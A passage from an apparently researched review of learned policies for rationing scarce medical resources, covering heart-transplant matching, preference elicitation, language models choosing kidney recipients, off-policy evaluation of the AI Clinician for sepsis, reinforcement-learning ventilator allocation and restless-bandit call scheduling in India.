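| Myopic policy | 1,317 | 1,638 | 1,644 |

Over the three months, the two changes together close 84% of the gap between the current policy and the myopic one. If the predictions are right, the OPTN could get most of the benefit while keeping its tiers, which would be much easier to explain and test than a new system.

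Two other experiments varied the myopic policy's operating conditions. When centres had to accept every offer, the policy's total rose by about 23%. Raising the maximum distance between donor and patient from 500 to 1,000 nautical miles added about 20%, and raising it to 2,000 added another 8%. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the distance result may be unreliable, because most hearts in the registry travelled only a short distance.

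They also tested batching. Doctors can keep a brain-dead donor's heart stable for a day or two, so the program can wait for several donors and then find the best set of matches. The program matched each batch once it had five donors or 48 hours had passed since the first. In simulations where centres accepted every heart, batching added 39 life-years in January, 20 in February and 57 in March, or about 2% overall. Smaller batches sometimes did worse than no batching. The simulation also assumes that no heart deteriorates during the wait. The gain is so small that losing even a few hearts could cancel it.

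### Potentials

A policy can also allow for later donors without making anyone wait. In an example adapted from Zilberstein and colleagues, a type O heart arrives that would give a type AB patient 10 more years or a type O patient 9. The myopic policy chooses the AB patient. The next heart is type A, which the O patient can't use, so it goes to waste and the total is 10 years. If the O patient had received the first heart, the AB patient could have gained 10 years from the second, for a total of 19.

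A potential is a number that represents the value of keeping a patient on the list for a later heart. The policy subtracts it from the predicted gain and picks the patient with the highest result:

score = predicted gain − potential

If the AB patient has a potential of 2 and the O patient has none, the AB patient scores 8 for the first heart and the O patient scores 9. The O patient receives it, and the AB patient gets the next one.

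Anagnostides and colleagues had already tried potentials that depended only on blood type. They found the values by running the simulator repeatedly with different settings, and the result beat the myopic policy by 31 life-years a month, or 1.6%. Such a search is too slow for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so Zilberstein and colleagues developed another method:

1. They take a past period in which every donor and patient is known and calculate the set of matches with the largest total predicted gain. Each heart and each patient can appear in at most one match. A standard solver does this in seconds.
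2. For each heart, they record which patient this perfect-foresight calculation chose and who else was available.
3. They train the potentials so that the policy, which can't see the future, gives the chosen patient the highest score. In the best version, training maximises exp(score of the chosen patient) / sum of exp(score) over all available patients.

The training data came from January to March 2019. To get more variety, the researchers resampled those donors and patients and gave them new arrival dates, but kept each patient's medical course. They then tested the policies on the real sequence of events from April to December.

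| Policy | Predicted life-years gained per month | Share of the perfect-foresight total |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1,422 | 40.9% |
| Points score | 2,354 | 67.7% |
| Myopic | 3,280 | 94.4% |
| Best linear potentials | 3,297 | 94.9% |
| Neural-network potentials | 3,302 | 95.0% |
| Perfect foresight | 3,475 | 100% |

Zilberstein and colleagues' best policy reaches 95% of the perfect-foresight total, which they call near-optimal, but the myopic policy reaches 94.4%. The network beat the myopic policy in all nine months, by an average of 22 life-years, or 0.7%. Nearly all of the improvement over the current rules therefore comes from ranking patients by predicted survival, and the case for these policies depends mainly on the two Cox models.

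The comparison with a points score is also somewhat indirect, because the OPTN has published preliminary attributes for hearts but no weights. The researchers chose weights that maximised life-years. The same kind of score, fitted with a different method, yielded only 1,688 life-years a month. A committee choosing weights would also consider goals other than life-years.

### One model guides the policy and grades it

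A new policy mostly picks patients who did not receive those hearts in 2019, so their outcomes are counterfactual. All three papers estimate these outcomes with the same pair of Cox predictions that the policies use to choose patients. The myopic policy picks the patient with the largest predicted gain, and its score is the sum of those predicted gains. The perfect-foresight calculation maximises the same sum. It uses the actual future arrivals of donors and patients, but relies on the Cox models to predict how long patients will live.

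Every total the simulator records includes the model's errors, so training a policy to maximise that total selects for errors that raise it. Suppose a heart would give a sicker patient 8 more years and a stable patient 6, but the model predicts 8 and 10. A policy that maximises the predicted total would give the heart to the stable patient, and the simulator would record a gain of 10 years when the real gain was 6.

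| Policy | Hearts to sicker patients | Hearts to stable patients | Recorded gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 20 | 840 years | 760 years |
| Myopic | 0 | 100 | 1,000 years | 600 years |

The myopic policy appears 19% better than the current one but is 21% worse. A larger test would not reveal this, because the same error would affect every additional patient.

The problem arises if the model is wrong about whole groups, and there are signs that it may be. Imprecision alone doesn't cause it. If the model were right on average for every combination of patient and heart, including combinations that doctors have avoided, its errors would cancel out even among the chosen patients.

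*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), the latest of the three papers, estimates that the current policy gains an average of only 4.53 years per heart. Median survival after a heart transplant is more than 10 years. If recipients under the current policy live about that long, the model must be predicting that they would live more than five years without a transplant. That seems very long for patients who got priority because they were in danger of dying soon.

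A possible cause is how Anagnostides and colleagues fitted the waiting-list model. They censored patients on the day they received a heart, and they describe no correction like the one that raised estimated mortality among Eurotransplant's liver patients. Without such a correction, a model will tend to overestimate how long urgent patients would survive without a transplant and underestimate how much a transplant helps them. This would make the current policy look wasteful and give an advantage to policies that pass over urgent patients. It could also explain why many transplants had a negative predicted gain when the researchers simulated the current policy.

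The simulator may also hide the harm of passing over these patients. If a patient received a heart in 2019 but doesn't get one in the simulation, no record shows what would have happened next. Anagnostides and colleagues assume that such patients stay stable until the simulation ends.

The totals also depend on how the researchers summarise a survival curve. For April 2019, the myopic policy gained 1,926 life-years in the December 2025 paper and 3,119 in the paper on potentials, although both runs assumed that centres accept every offer. Neither paper explains the difference. The later paper used average survival, while the earlier one used the median because the average depends on the far end of the curve, where data are scarce.

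Testing on later months gives some protection. The neural network wasn't trained on data from April to December 2019, so it can't have memorised the order in which donors arrived. But the preference paper's Cox models used data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test months and the patients' later outcomes. A Cox model with 120 inputs and 60,055 transplants can memorise little about individuals, so this leak probably matters less than using one model for both jobs.

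### Evidence that would make the case stronger

The most useful addition would be a separate outcome model for grading. Researchers could fit one model to half of the transplant centres and use it to choose patients, then grade those choices with a model fitted to the other half. Chance errors in the first model would then no longer raise the policy's score. Both models would still lack whatever the registry leaves out, such as how frail a patient looked, so the second should also use a different method and correct for patients who left the list for a transplant.

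Researchers could run some checks without building a new model. The registry records how long the 2019 recipients lived, so they could compare that survival with the predictions, especially for any recipients whose predicted gain was negative. They could also do input-output validation, which none of the three papers reports.

A test on more recent years would show whether the advantage has lasted. The period from April to December 2019 came right after the training months, so many of the same patients were still waiting, and it ended before the pandemic. A stricter test would fit every part of the system, including the Cox models, to data up to 2018 and then test it on donors and patients from several years later.

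Results broken down by patient group could show harm that is not visible in the totals. The paper on potentials reports rates by blood type and finds that type O patients have the fewest transplants and the highest risk of death under every policy. No paper gives results by age or status, although a policy that maximises life-years will probably favour younger patients and may pass over those with status 1.

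Centres would also respond to a new policy. The two 2026 papers assume that centres accept every heart, even though forced acceptance alone raised the myopic total by 23% in the 2025 paper. A policy that relies on test results and treatments also gives doctors reasons to change them, as Shore and colleagues feared with temporary pumps. The same group argued in a position paper that work on heart policies should account for incentives, but the centres in its simulations do not try to improve their patients' rank. Researchers could at least simulate moving some patients onto pumps and count how many hearts go to different patients as a result.

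### Turning people's priorities into a policy

Even a perfect outcome model would not settle whether life-years are the right goal. The UK liver score's five-year limit pushed younger patients down the list, which shows how much the choice of goal can matter. The preference paper describes an attempt to learn the goal from people.

For the lung score, the OPTN asked people to compare patient attributes, such as blood type and distance. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, and that people should say what results they want from the system. The history of the lung score supports them. The 2023 correction greatly increased type O patients' advantage without changing the official weight for blood type, so nobody could have known from the weight what result they were choosing.

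Participants in the heart study compared two sets of national results and either chose the better one or answered that they were too close to call. In one comparison, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year and 10.4 life-years per heart instead of 9.7, but 95 fewer transplants. The method assumes that a person's overall score for a set of results is a weighted sum of six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1.

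Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose only life-years and waiting-list survival mattered, with weights that add up to 1. If option A is 0.1 better on life-years and option B is 0.2 better on survival, someone who prefers A must give life-years a weight of at least two-thirds. The program chooses each new question to narrow the remaining range. After 30 questions, it switches to a slower method that eliminates candidate weightings until it reaches a set precision. This method is guaranteed to reach that precision if the answers are consistent.

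Twenty-six people finished, answering 40 questions on average. The researchers averaged their weights, replaced life-years with the resulting score in the perfect-foresight calculation, and trained new potentials to imitate that calculation. The table shows the weights and the simulated results for April to December 2019. "Hard to match" means having type O blood or antibodies against more than half of donors.

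| Outcome | Weight | Current policy | Myopic | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, deprived communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
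| Average distance in miles | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The preference-based policy reaches 95% of the perfect-foresight score of 0.466, and the current policy reaches 66%. But the myopic policy, which uses none of the participants' answers, achieves 92% of the improvement over the current policy. Using the answers did change who received hearts, mainly by raising the transplant rate in deprived communities by 5.4 percentage points compared with the myopic policy.

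Participants gave the second-largest weight to survival on the waiting list, but it hardly differs between the policies. This is surprising, because preventing deaths among waiting patients is a main purpose of the current policy but not a direct aim of the myopic one. If the simulator still assumes that patients who don't receive a heart stay stable, it can't show most of the deaths that would result from giving urgent patients less priority. The participants' concern about these deaths would then have almost no influence on the policy.

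The sample is also a weak basis for a national goal. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates. Another 22 people quit, typically after a few questions, and the study excluded them. Participants disagreed widely about hard-to-match patients. Their weights for that outcome averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

To check the learned weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding ties. This is fair evidence that a weighted sum describes how people compare such results, but it doesn't show that they would accept the policy after seeing which patients it passes over. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation to examine this kind of modelling.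 They warn that models unable to represent how people make moral decisions may be inaccurate and lose people's trust.

### Language models choosing between kidney patients

Another way to bring in human values is to compare a model's choices with people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), presented at a conference in June 2026, compared how AI chatbots and people choose kidney recipients. Fetzer (2026), in Penn State University's *Who gets the kidney?*, describes the human participants as having no specified medical training. In September 2026, Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported that chatbots choose differently from human doctors, a comparison the study didn't make.

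Dickerson and colleagues took answers from earlier surveys and gave the same choices to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. In one set of 14 questions, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Each model answered the set 60 times.

The models mostly made the same choice as the majority of people when one patient was younger or drank less and everything else was equal. They differed more over dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients who had fewer. When several traits conflicted, people tended to put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, whereas both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. On questions that had divided people in an earlier survey, most models often gave the minority's answer. The models gave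 more weight to expected years gained and to hours worked after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time.

The models' choices were also more uniform than people's. People chose against the majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it much more often than the models did.

Dickerson and colleagues criticize this uniformity because it hides reasonable disagreement. That criticism is fair for a chatbot advising an ethics committee but less convincing for an allocation policy, which should treat identical patients identically. A policy that followed the minority view in 17% of cases would reflect the spread of opinion, but it would seem arbitrary to patients.

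Training on survey answers made the models' answers more like people's. After training on 3,960 examples, Qwen3 14B predicted 77% of new answers correctly, up from 58%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same answers reached 78%. The heart study found something similar among the 13 participants who had explained their choices. The weighted sum predicted 82% of their answers, and the best language-model method, which used GPT-6 Luna, predicted 79%. A committee that wants to model people's priorities can therefore use a formula it can read.

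Comparisons of this kind can show whether a model reproduces a particular group's choices, but not whether those choices are good or whether a policy based on them would save lives. The scenarios leave out medical compatibility and logistics, and Dickerson and colleagues present them as a way to study value judgements rather than as a test of a clinical policy. The human answers come mostly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations.

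A choice between two patients also doesn't show which facts people think a policy may use. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 UK adults which facts may be used to allocate livers. Most accepted predictions of whether a patient would take their medication (79%) or drink less (77%), but only 21% accepted predictions of a patient's contribution to society. This suggests that many people would object to a policy that counted the hours a patient was likely to work after a transplant, even if it otherwise matched their choices.

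## Ventilators and sepsis treatment judged from hospital records

The heart policies looked good partly because the model that chose the patients also predicted how long they would live. Off-policy evaluation can reduce this problem because it uses the recorded outcomes of patients whose doctors made the same choices the new policy would have made. Intensive care seems well suited to the method because doctors there face the same decisions every few hours and hospitals record most of them.

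The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a condition in which an infection makes organs fail. The system doesn't ration anything, so it is easier to evaluate than a rule for allocating scarce ventilators, but researchers still disagree about what its results mean.

### How the AI Clinician learned

Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best combination for a particular patient is uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for the best combination using reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward.

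The data came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and used the measurements at each step to assign the patient to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. Using 80% of the admissions, the researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another, then calculated which action in each state gave the best chance of eventual survival. The calculation used a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

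The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one with the best cautious estimate of performance on the remaining Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The doctors' treatment had a median score of 56.9 there, and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. A score of 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients or slightly fewer would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. The main change was less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

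### Importance sampling and the shrinking sample

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's advice, so its score is an estimate from patients treated in the ordinary way. The basic method is importance sampling. For N patients with recorded rewards R, it estimates the value of a new policy as

value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Each patient's weight w is a product over every step of the stay:

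w = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that doctors take it)

Both probabilities depend on the patient's state at that step. If the new policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the top of the fraction is 1 if the doctor chose that action too and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement therefore removes the patient from the estimate. The method also needs the same assumption as the organ-matching models, that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

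Suppose doctors choose the new policy's action 80% of the time at each of 20 steps. Then only about 1.2% of records (0.8²⁰) follow the policy throughout, or roughly 115 of 10,000 patients. Each represents 87 patients. If a fifth of the 115 die, the margin of error on the death rate is about ±7 percentage points, compared with less than ±1 point if all 10,000 records could be used.

| How often doctors agree with the policy at each step | Records out of 10,000 that match for 5 steps | Records that match for 20 steps |
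|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,738 | 3,585 |
| 90% | 5,905 | 1,216 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 115 |
| 60% | 778 | Fewer than 1 |

A policy has fewer chances to differ from the doctors during a short stay, so the matching records come disproportionately from patients who left intensive care quickly. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using 3,855 held-out sepsis patients from the Boston database. For a policy they had learned, an average of only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

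These counts are a simple version of the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. When weights vary, the usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 24 patients each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 24, the effective sample size is 48²/600, or about 3.8 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming that their policy takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every record then counts toward the estimate, but each disagreement usually cuts a patient's weight so sharply that the estimate still depends mostly on the close matches.

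### Weighted, doubly robust and model-based estimates

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

This introduces some bias in small samples, but the result can't fall outside the range of rewards that patients received. The AI Clinician's score is this kind of estimate.

A model-based estimate needs no matching records. The analyst fits a model of how patients change after each action and simulates the new policy with it. The estimate varies little from one sample to the next, but it includes all the model's errors.

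Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. For a single decision, each patient contributes

predicted reward for the new policy's action + w × (actual reward − predicted reward for the actual action)

The first part uses the model for everyone, and the second corrects it with the records of patients whose treatment matched the new policy. For example, if the model predicts 90% survival under the new policy, but survival among matching patients is 5 percentage points lower than it predicted for them, the estimate becomes 85%. For a series of decisions, analysts make a similar correction at every step. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the assumed probabilities of the doctors' actions are right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". With only 25 matching patients, though, the correction is mostly noise.

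Gottesman and colleagues tried these methods on a policy with 750 states and 25 actions, much like the AI Clinician's. Possible values ran from −100 to 100.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling and doubly robust, unweighted | Values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range |
| Weighted importance sampling | Plausible values with a wide spread; never treating anyone seemed to work best |
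| Weighted doubly robust | A narrower spread, with the learned policy ahead of the doctors |
| Model-based | A very narrow spread around 70 |

The model-based result looks the most precise but is the least believable. Because later rewards counted for less, the doctors' treatment was worth about 30, and even a policy with no deaths would have been worth only about 50. Reaching 70 would have required both no deaths and stays about half as long. The weighted doubly robust estimate relied on the same kind of model and had some of the same upward bias.

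The policy of never treating anyone appears to succeed because weighted importance sampling evaluates it using only patients who received neither drug at any point in their stay. These patients were healthier to begin with, so few of them died.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote that 2018 study, which appeared six months before their own results. Outsiders then raised the same concerns about the finished system. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a graph in the original paper in which a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They also argued that when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the scoring counts the death against the doctors but hardly at all against a learned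 policy that would have treated the patient differently.

They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. They trained their own version with one-hour steps, and for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure.

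In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They rejected the reproduction because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. This is a fair objection, since one of the main decisions in sepsis is whether to start a drug at all. They conceded that the four-hour time step was coarse.

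Their answer on the no-drug policy is less convincing. They explained that the method had graded it only on the healthiest patients, and that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This rules out the most extreme form of the problem, but they also conceded that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, and a milder selection of easy cases could still have raised the AI Clinician's score. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) later described the no-drug result as recurring, citing several sepsis studies in which the evaluation that favoured a learned policy also favoured giving no drugs.

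The reply included two new checks. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so most of the advice had some precedent. But 5% agreement is very little for importance sampling, because if doctors agree that rarely at two successive steps, only one record in 400 still matches. The developers also ran the doctors' own policy through their model of patients and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with a recorded 22.5%. This is input-output validation of the old policy, and it provides little evidence about treatments doctors rarely gave.

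As a second piece of evidence, the original paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's advice. Gottesman and colleagues had already found this pattern for their own learned policy, and then drew the same graph for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone. Both produced a similar curve, because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often whatever the policy recommends. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in their graph, which averaged the difference between actual and recommended doses over the whole stay. A patient who received a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match.

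Researchers continue to project large benefits from hospital records. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, discusses a 2025 model for timing the drug vasopressin. Its developers studied more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81. This result has an E-value of about 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could account for all of it if linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. In intensive care, a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could easily be linked that strongly to both.

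### Testing the advice on doctors

Trials of the AI Clinician with live data have moved slowly. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in two NHS trusts without showing the results to the doctors on duty. Off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations in batches, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for the next stage. That stage would put the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants including the doctors. A 2026 copy of the entry still listed the study as not yet enrolling. The study is meant to test whether the system works in real time, and the developers leave the effect on patients to a later randomised trial.

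Simulations have also tested whether doctors would catch bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin. Each treated six patients and received unsafe advice for two of them. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked a senior colleague for help. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, so a good policy would lose part of its benefit in practice. The unsafe recommendations were sudden overdoses or underdoses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. Doctors would probably stop fewer of the subtler mistakes that a policy with a good average score is more likely to make.

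Averaging over all patients can mask such mistakes, as a newer sepsis model shows. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model with weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients. Overall, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' treatment (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). In complex cases, where the plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower. That deficit was not statistically significant on its own, but the drop from simpler cases was.

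They then gave 228 American doctors up to six complex written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| | Decisions the experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI advice | 47.1% |
| Always following the model's single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Doctors who saw that recommendation | 56.3% |
| Doctors who saw only treatments to avoid | 42.9% |

Doctors shown poor advice often chose a better neighbouring dose. Their advantage over unaided doctors was not statistically significant, but they clearly did much better than the model. Off-policy evaluation compares always following the advice with having none, and neither resembles what these doctors did. The benchmark was expert opinion, so the experiment can't show whether more patients would survive. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, concludes that most AI models for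 intensive care are still in development or validation.

### Learning who gets a ventilator

During the pandemic, US states wrote protocols for deciding who would get a ventilator if hospitals ran out. New York's used SOFA, a score that adds up the degree of failure in six organ systems. Maryland's and Pennsylvania's also gave priority to younger patients and those without serious chronic illness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained an allocation policy to replace such rules.

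The policy makes a decision once a day for the whole unit. Its input, the state, contains 38 facts about each patient, such as vital signs and other illnesses, and whether the patient is already on a ventilator. It also includes running totals of how many Black, White, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. The action is a yes or no for every bed, with no more yeses than there are ventilators. In the main experiments, patients keep a ventilator until they no longer need it. The daily reward is

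patients discharged alive − patients who die or are refused − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × inequality

The inequality term compares each group's share p of the patients who needed a ventilator with its share q of those who received one:

inequality = sum over groups of p × ln(p / q)

This is zero when the shares are equal. Suppose two groups each make up half of the patients, but one gets 60% of the ventilators. The inequality is about 0.02, which costs the policy 20 points a day, as much as 20 deaths. (The printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, but the paper calls it a penalty and the results fit that reading.)

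A neural network estimates each patient's expected future reward with and without a ventilator. Available ventilators go to the patients with the largest difference between the two estimates. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, so each patient's estimates can depend on the other patients in the unit. Li and colleagues trained a separate version for each number of ventilators from 1 to 85.

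They used 11,773 admissions to one health system, all of patients who had received a ventilator. Training used a simulator that replayed real patients in random order. For the test, they used 5,271 later admissions, from October 2021 to January 2023, and assumed that the hospitals had only 40 ventilators when peak demand was 85. In the table, 100% survival means as many survivors as there would be with enough ventilators for everyone, and 0% means no survivors. The last column is the lowest group's allocation rate divided by the highest group's.

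| Policy | Survival | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| SOFA | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| SOFA, chronic illness and age | 82.0% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned, without the inequality term | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
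| Learned, with the inequality term | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The fair version of the learned policy saved the most lives and was nearly as even-handed as a lottery. Its survival rate was 3.4 points higher than the best existing protocol's, almost entirely because it treated more people. It gave ventilators to 81.9% of patients, compared with 78.3% under the protocol, and survival among those who received one was no better. Since both had the same 40 machines, the policy must have favoured patients who needed them for less time. This probably also explains why the version without the inequality term favoured White patients, who spent an average of 4.3 days on a ventilator, compared with 5.9 for Black patients and 6.5 for Hispanic patients.

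The test has an advantage over the heart simulations in that every patient had been on a ventilator, so the records show each patient's outcome with one and no model had to predict it. The records don't show what would have happened to any patient without a ventilator, so Li and colleagues assumed that every patient refused one would die.

A further experiment relaxed this assumption and also let the policies move ventilators between patients each day. When refusal was always fatal, the learned policy led the best protocol by 2.1 points (90.5% against 88.4%). When refusal was fatal 10% of the time, the lead was 0.2 points. In both cases, every refused patient had the same risk of death. A good triage policy would distinguish patients who can manage on an oxygen mask from those who would die within the hour without a ventilator, and these records can't show whether the learned policy could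 do that.

### Why rationing is harder to evaluate

Patients compete for ventilators as they do for livers, so one patient's treatment can affect another's outcome, which statisticians call interference. In an ordinary treatment study, each patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without. Under interference, a patient's outcome can depend on who else is treated, and there are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of 20 patients get a ventilator.

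Importance sampling then has to match whole units instead of single patients. If doctors and the new policy agree about each of 20 patients 80% of the time, they agree about all 20 on only 1.2% of days. Over five days with 20 decisions each, the chance that they agree throughout is about one in five billion. Treating each patient as a separate record would avoid this problem, but the analyst could then count benefits from more ventilators than the hospital owns.

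Hospitals that never ran out of ventilators have no records of doctors refusing one to a patient who needed it. The probability of refusal under the old policy is therefore zero, so calculating the importance weight for a refusal would require dividing by zero. More records from these hospitals won't help. Hospitals that did run out would have records of refusals, but mostly of patients whom doctors thought least likely to survive. Care for everyone may also have been worse at the time because staff were overstretched.

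One approach is to separate competition for a resource from direct effects on health. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) studies policies that choose a group of people jointly because the budget is fixed. It assumes that once the group is chosen, each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This is often reasonable for ventilators on a single day, and it allows more precise estimates from one trial. But the method requires a randomised trial, which ventilator policies don't have, and whether a patient is refused a ventilator today still depends on who received one last week.

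Other methods account for the direct effects of one person's treatment on others. *Causal Inference under Networked Interference and Intervention Policy Enhancement* (2020) bounds how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one when people in a network affect each other and capacity is limited. The analysis suggests that the best policy is hardest to find when only a small share of people can be treated, which is when rationing matters most.

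*Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) studies partial interference, in which people affect others only within their own group, such as a hospital. In its simulations, ignoring interference did little harm when the aim was the best average outcome within a limit on treatment. When the policy had to reach a target outcome, the method that ignored interference chose policies that missed the target. The treatment limit applies to the average probability of treatment, but a unit with 40 ventilators can never treat 41 patients at once, even if it treats only 30 the next day. There is still little evidence that such methods work on hospital records from a real shortage.

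## Learned allocation tested in the field in India, Sierra Leone and Greece

An Indian charity, the government of Sierra Leone and the Greek border authorities have each used a learned policy to allocate a scarce resource. In India and Sierra Leone, the new policy was assigned at random, so researchers could compare the people or districts under it with others that went without it. None of the organ scores described so far has been tested this way.

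### Choosing which mothers to call in India

The charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but staff can call only a few hundred women a week.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, one repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The problem is restless if the options change even when nobody chooses them. A woman counts as listening in a given week if she stays on at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Whether she listens the next week depends on whether she is listening now and whether someone calls her.

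Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once is computationally infeasible, so the program gives each woman a priority score called the Whittle index. Imagine that the charity earned a bonus for every week in which it didn't call her. The index is the smallest bonus that would make not calling as good as calling. If calls have no effect on women who are already listening, the index for a woman who has stopped is

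index = d × (rise in her chance of listening next week if called) × V

V = 1 / (1 − d × (chance that she keeps listening − chance that she returns without a call))

Here d is the discount factor for later weeks, and V is the discounted number of extra weeks of listening that follow from having her back. The table uses invented figures and d = 0.9.

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning without a call | 10% | 50% |
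| Chance of returning with a call | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of continuing once she listens | 90% | 60% |
| V | 3.57 | 1.10 |
| Whittle index | 0.96 | 0.40 |

A rule that looked only one week ahead would call Bina, because a call raises her chance by 40 points and Asha's by 30. The Whittle index puts Asha first because she is unlikely to return on her own and would probably keep listening if she returned. In simulations by Mate and colleagues, the one-week rule sometimes did worse than random choice. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) describes a method that beat the index in simulations of the same programme.

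The probabilities had to come from records in which few women had received a call. The ranking therefore depended heavily on the estimated effect of a call, which was its least certain input. To estimate that effect, Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved without calls, then pooled the data in each cluster. A few clusters still lacked data on calls, and the researchers filled those gaps with a rule of thumb. New participants join a cluster according to details such as age, education and income.

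### The trials of the calls

In April 2021, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. All the women kept receiving the recorded messages and could still request a call. The health workers didn't know which group each woman was in.

| | No calls from ARMMAN | Calls in order of enrolment | Calls by Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,667 | 7,668 | 7,668 |
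| Average calls per week | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| Net weeks of listening lost | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
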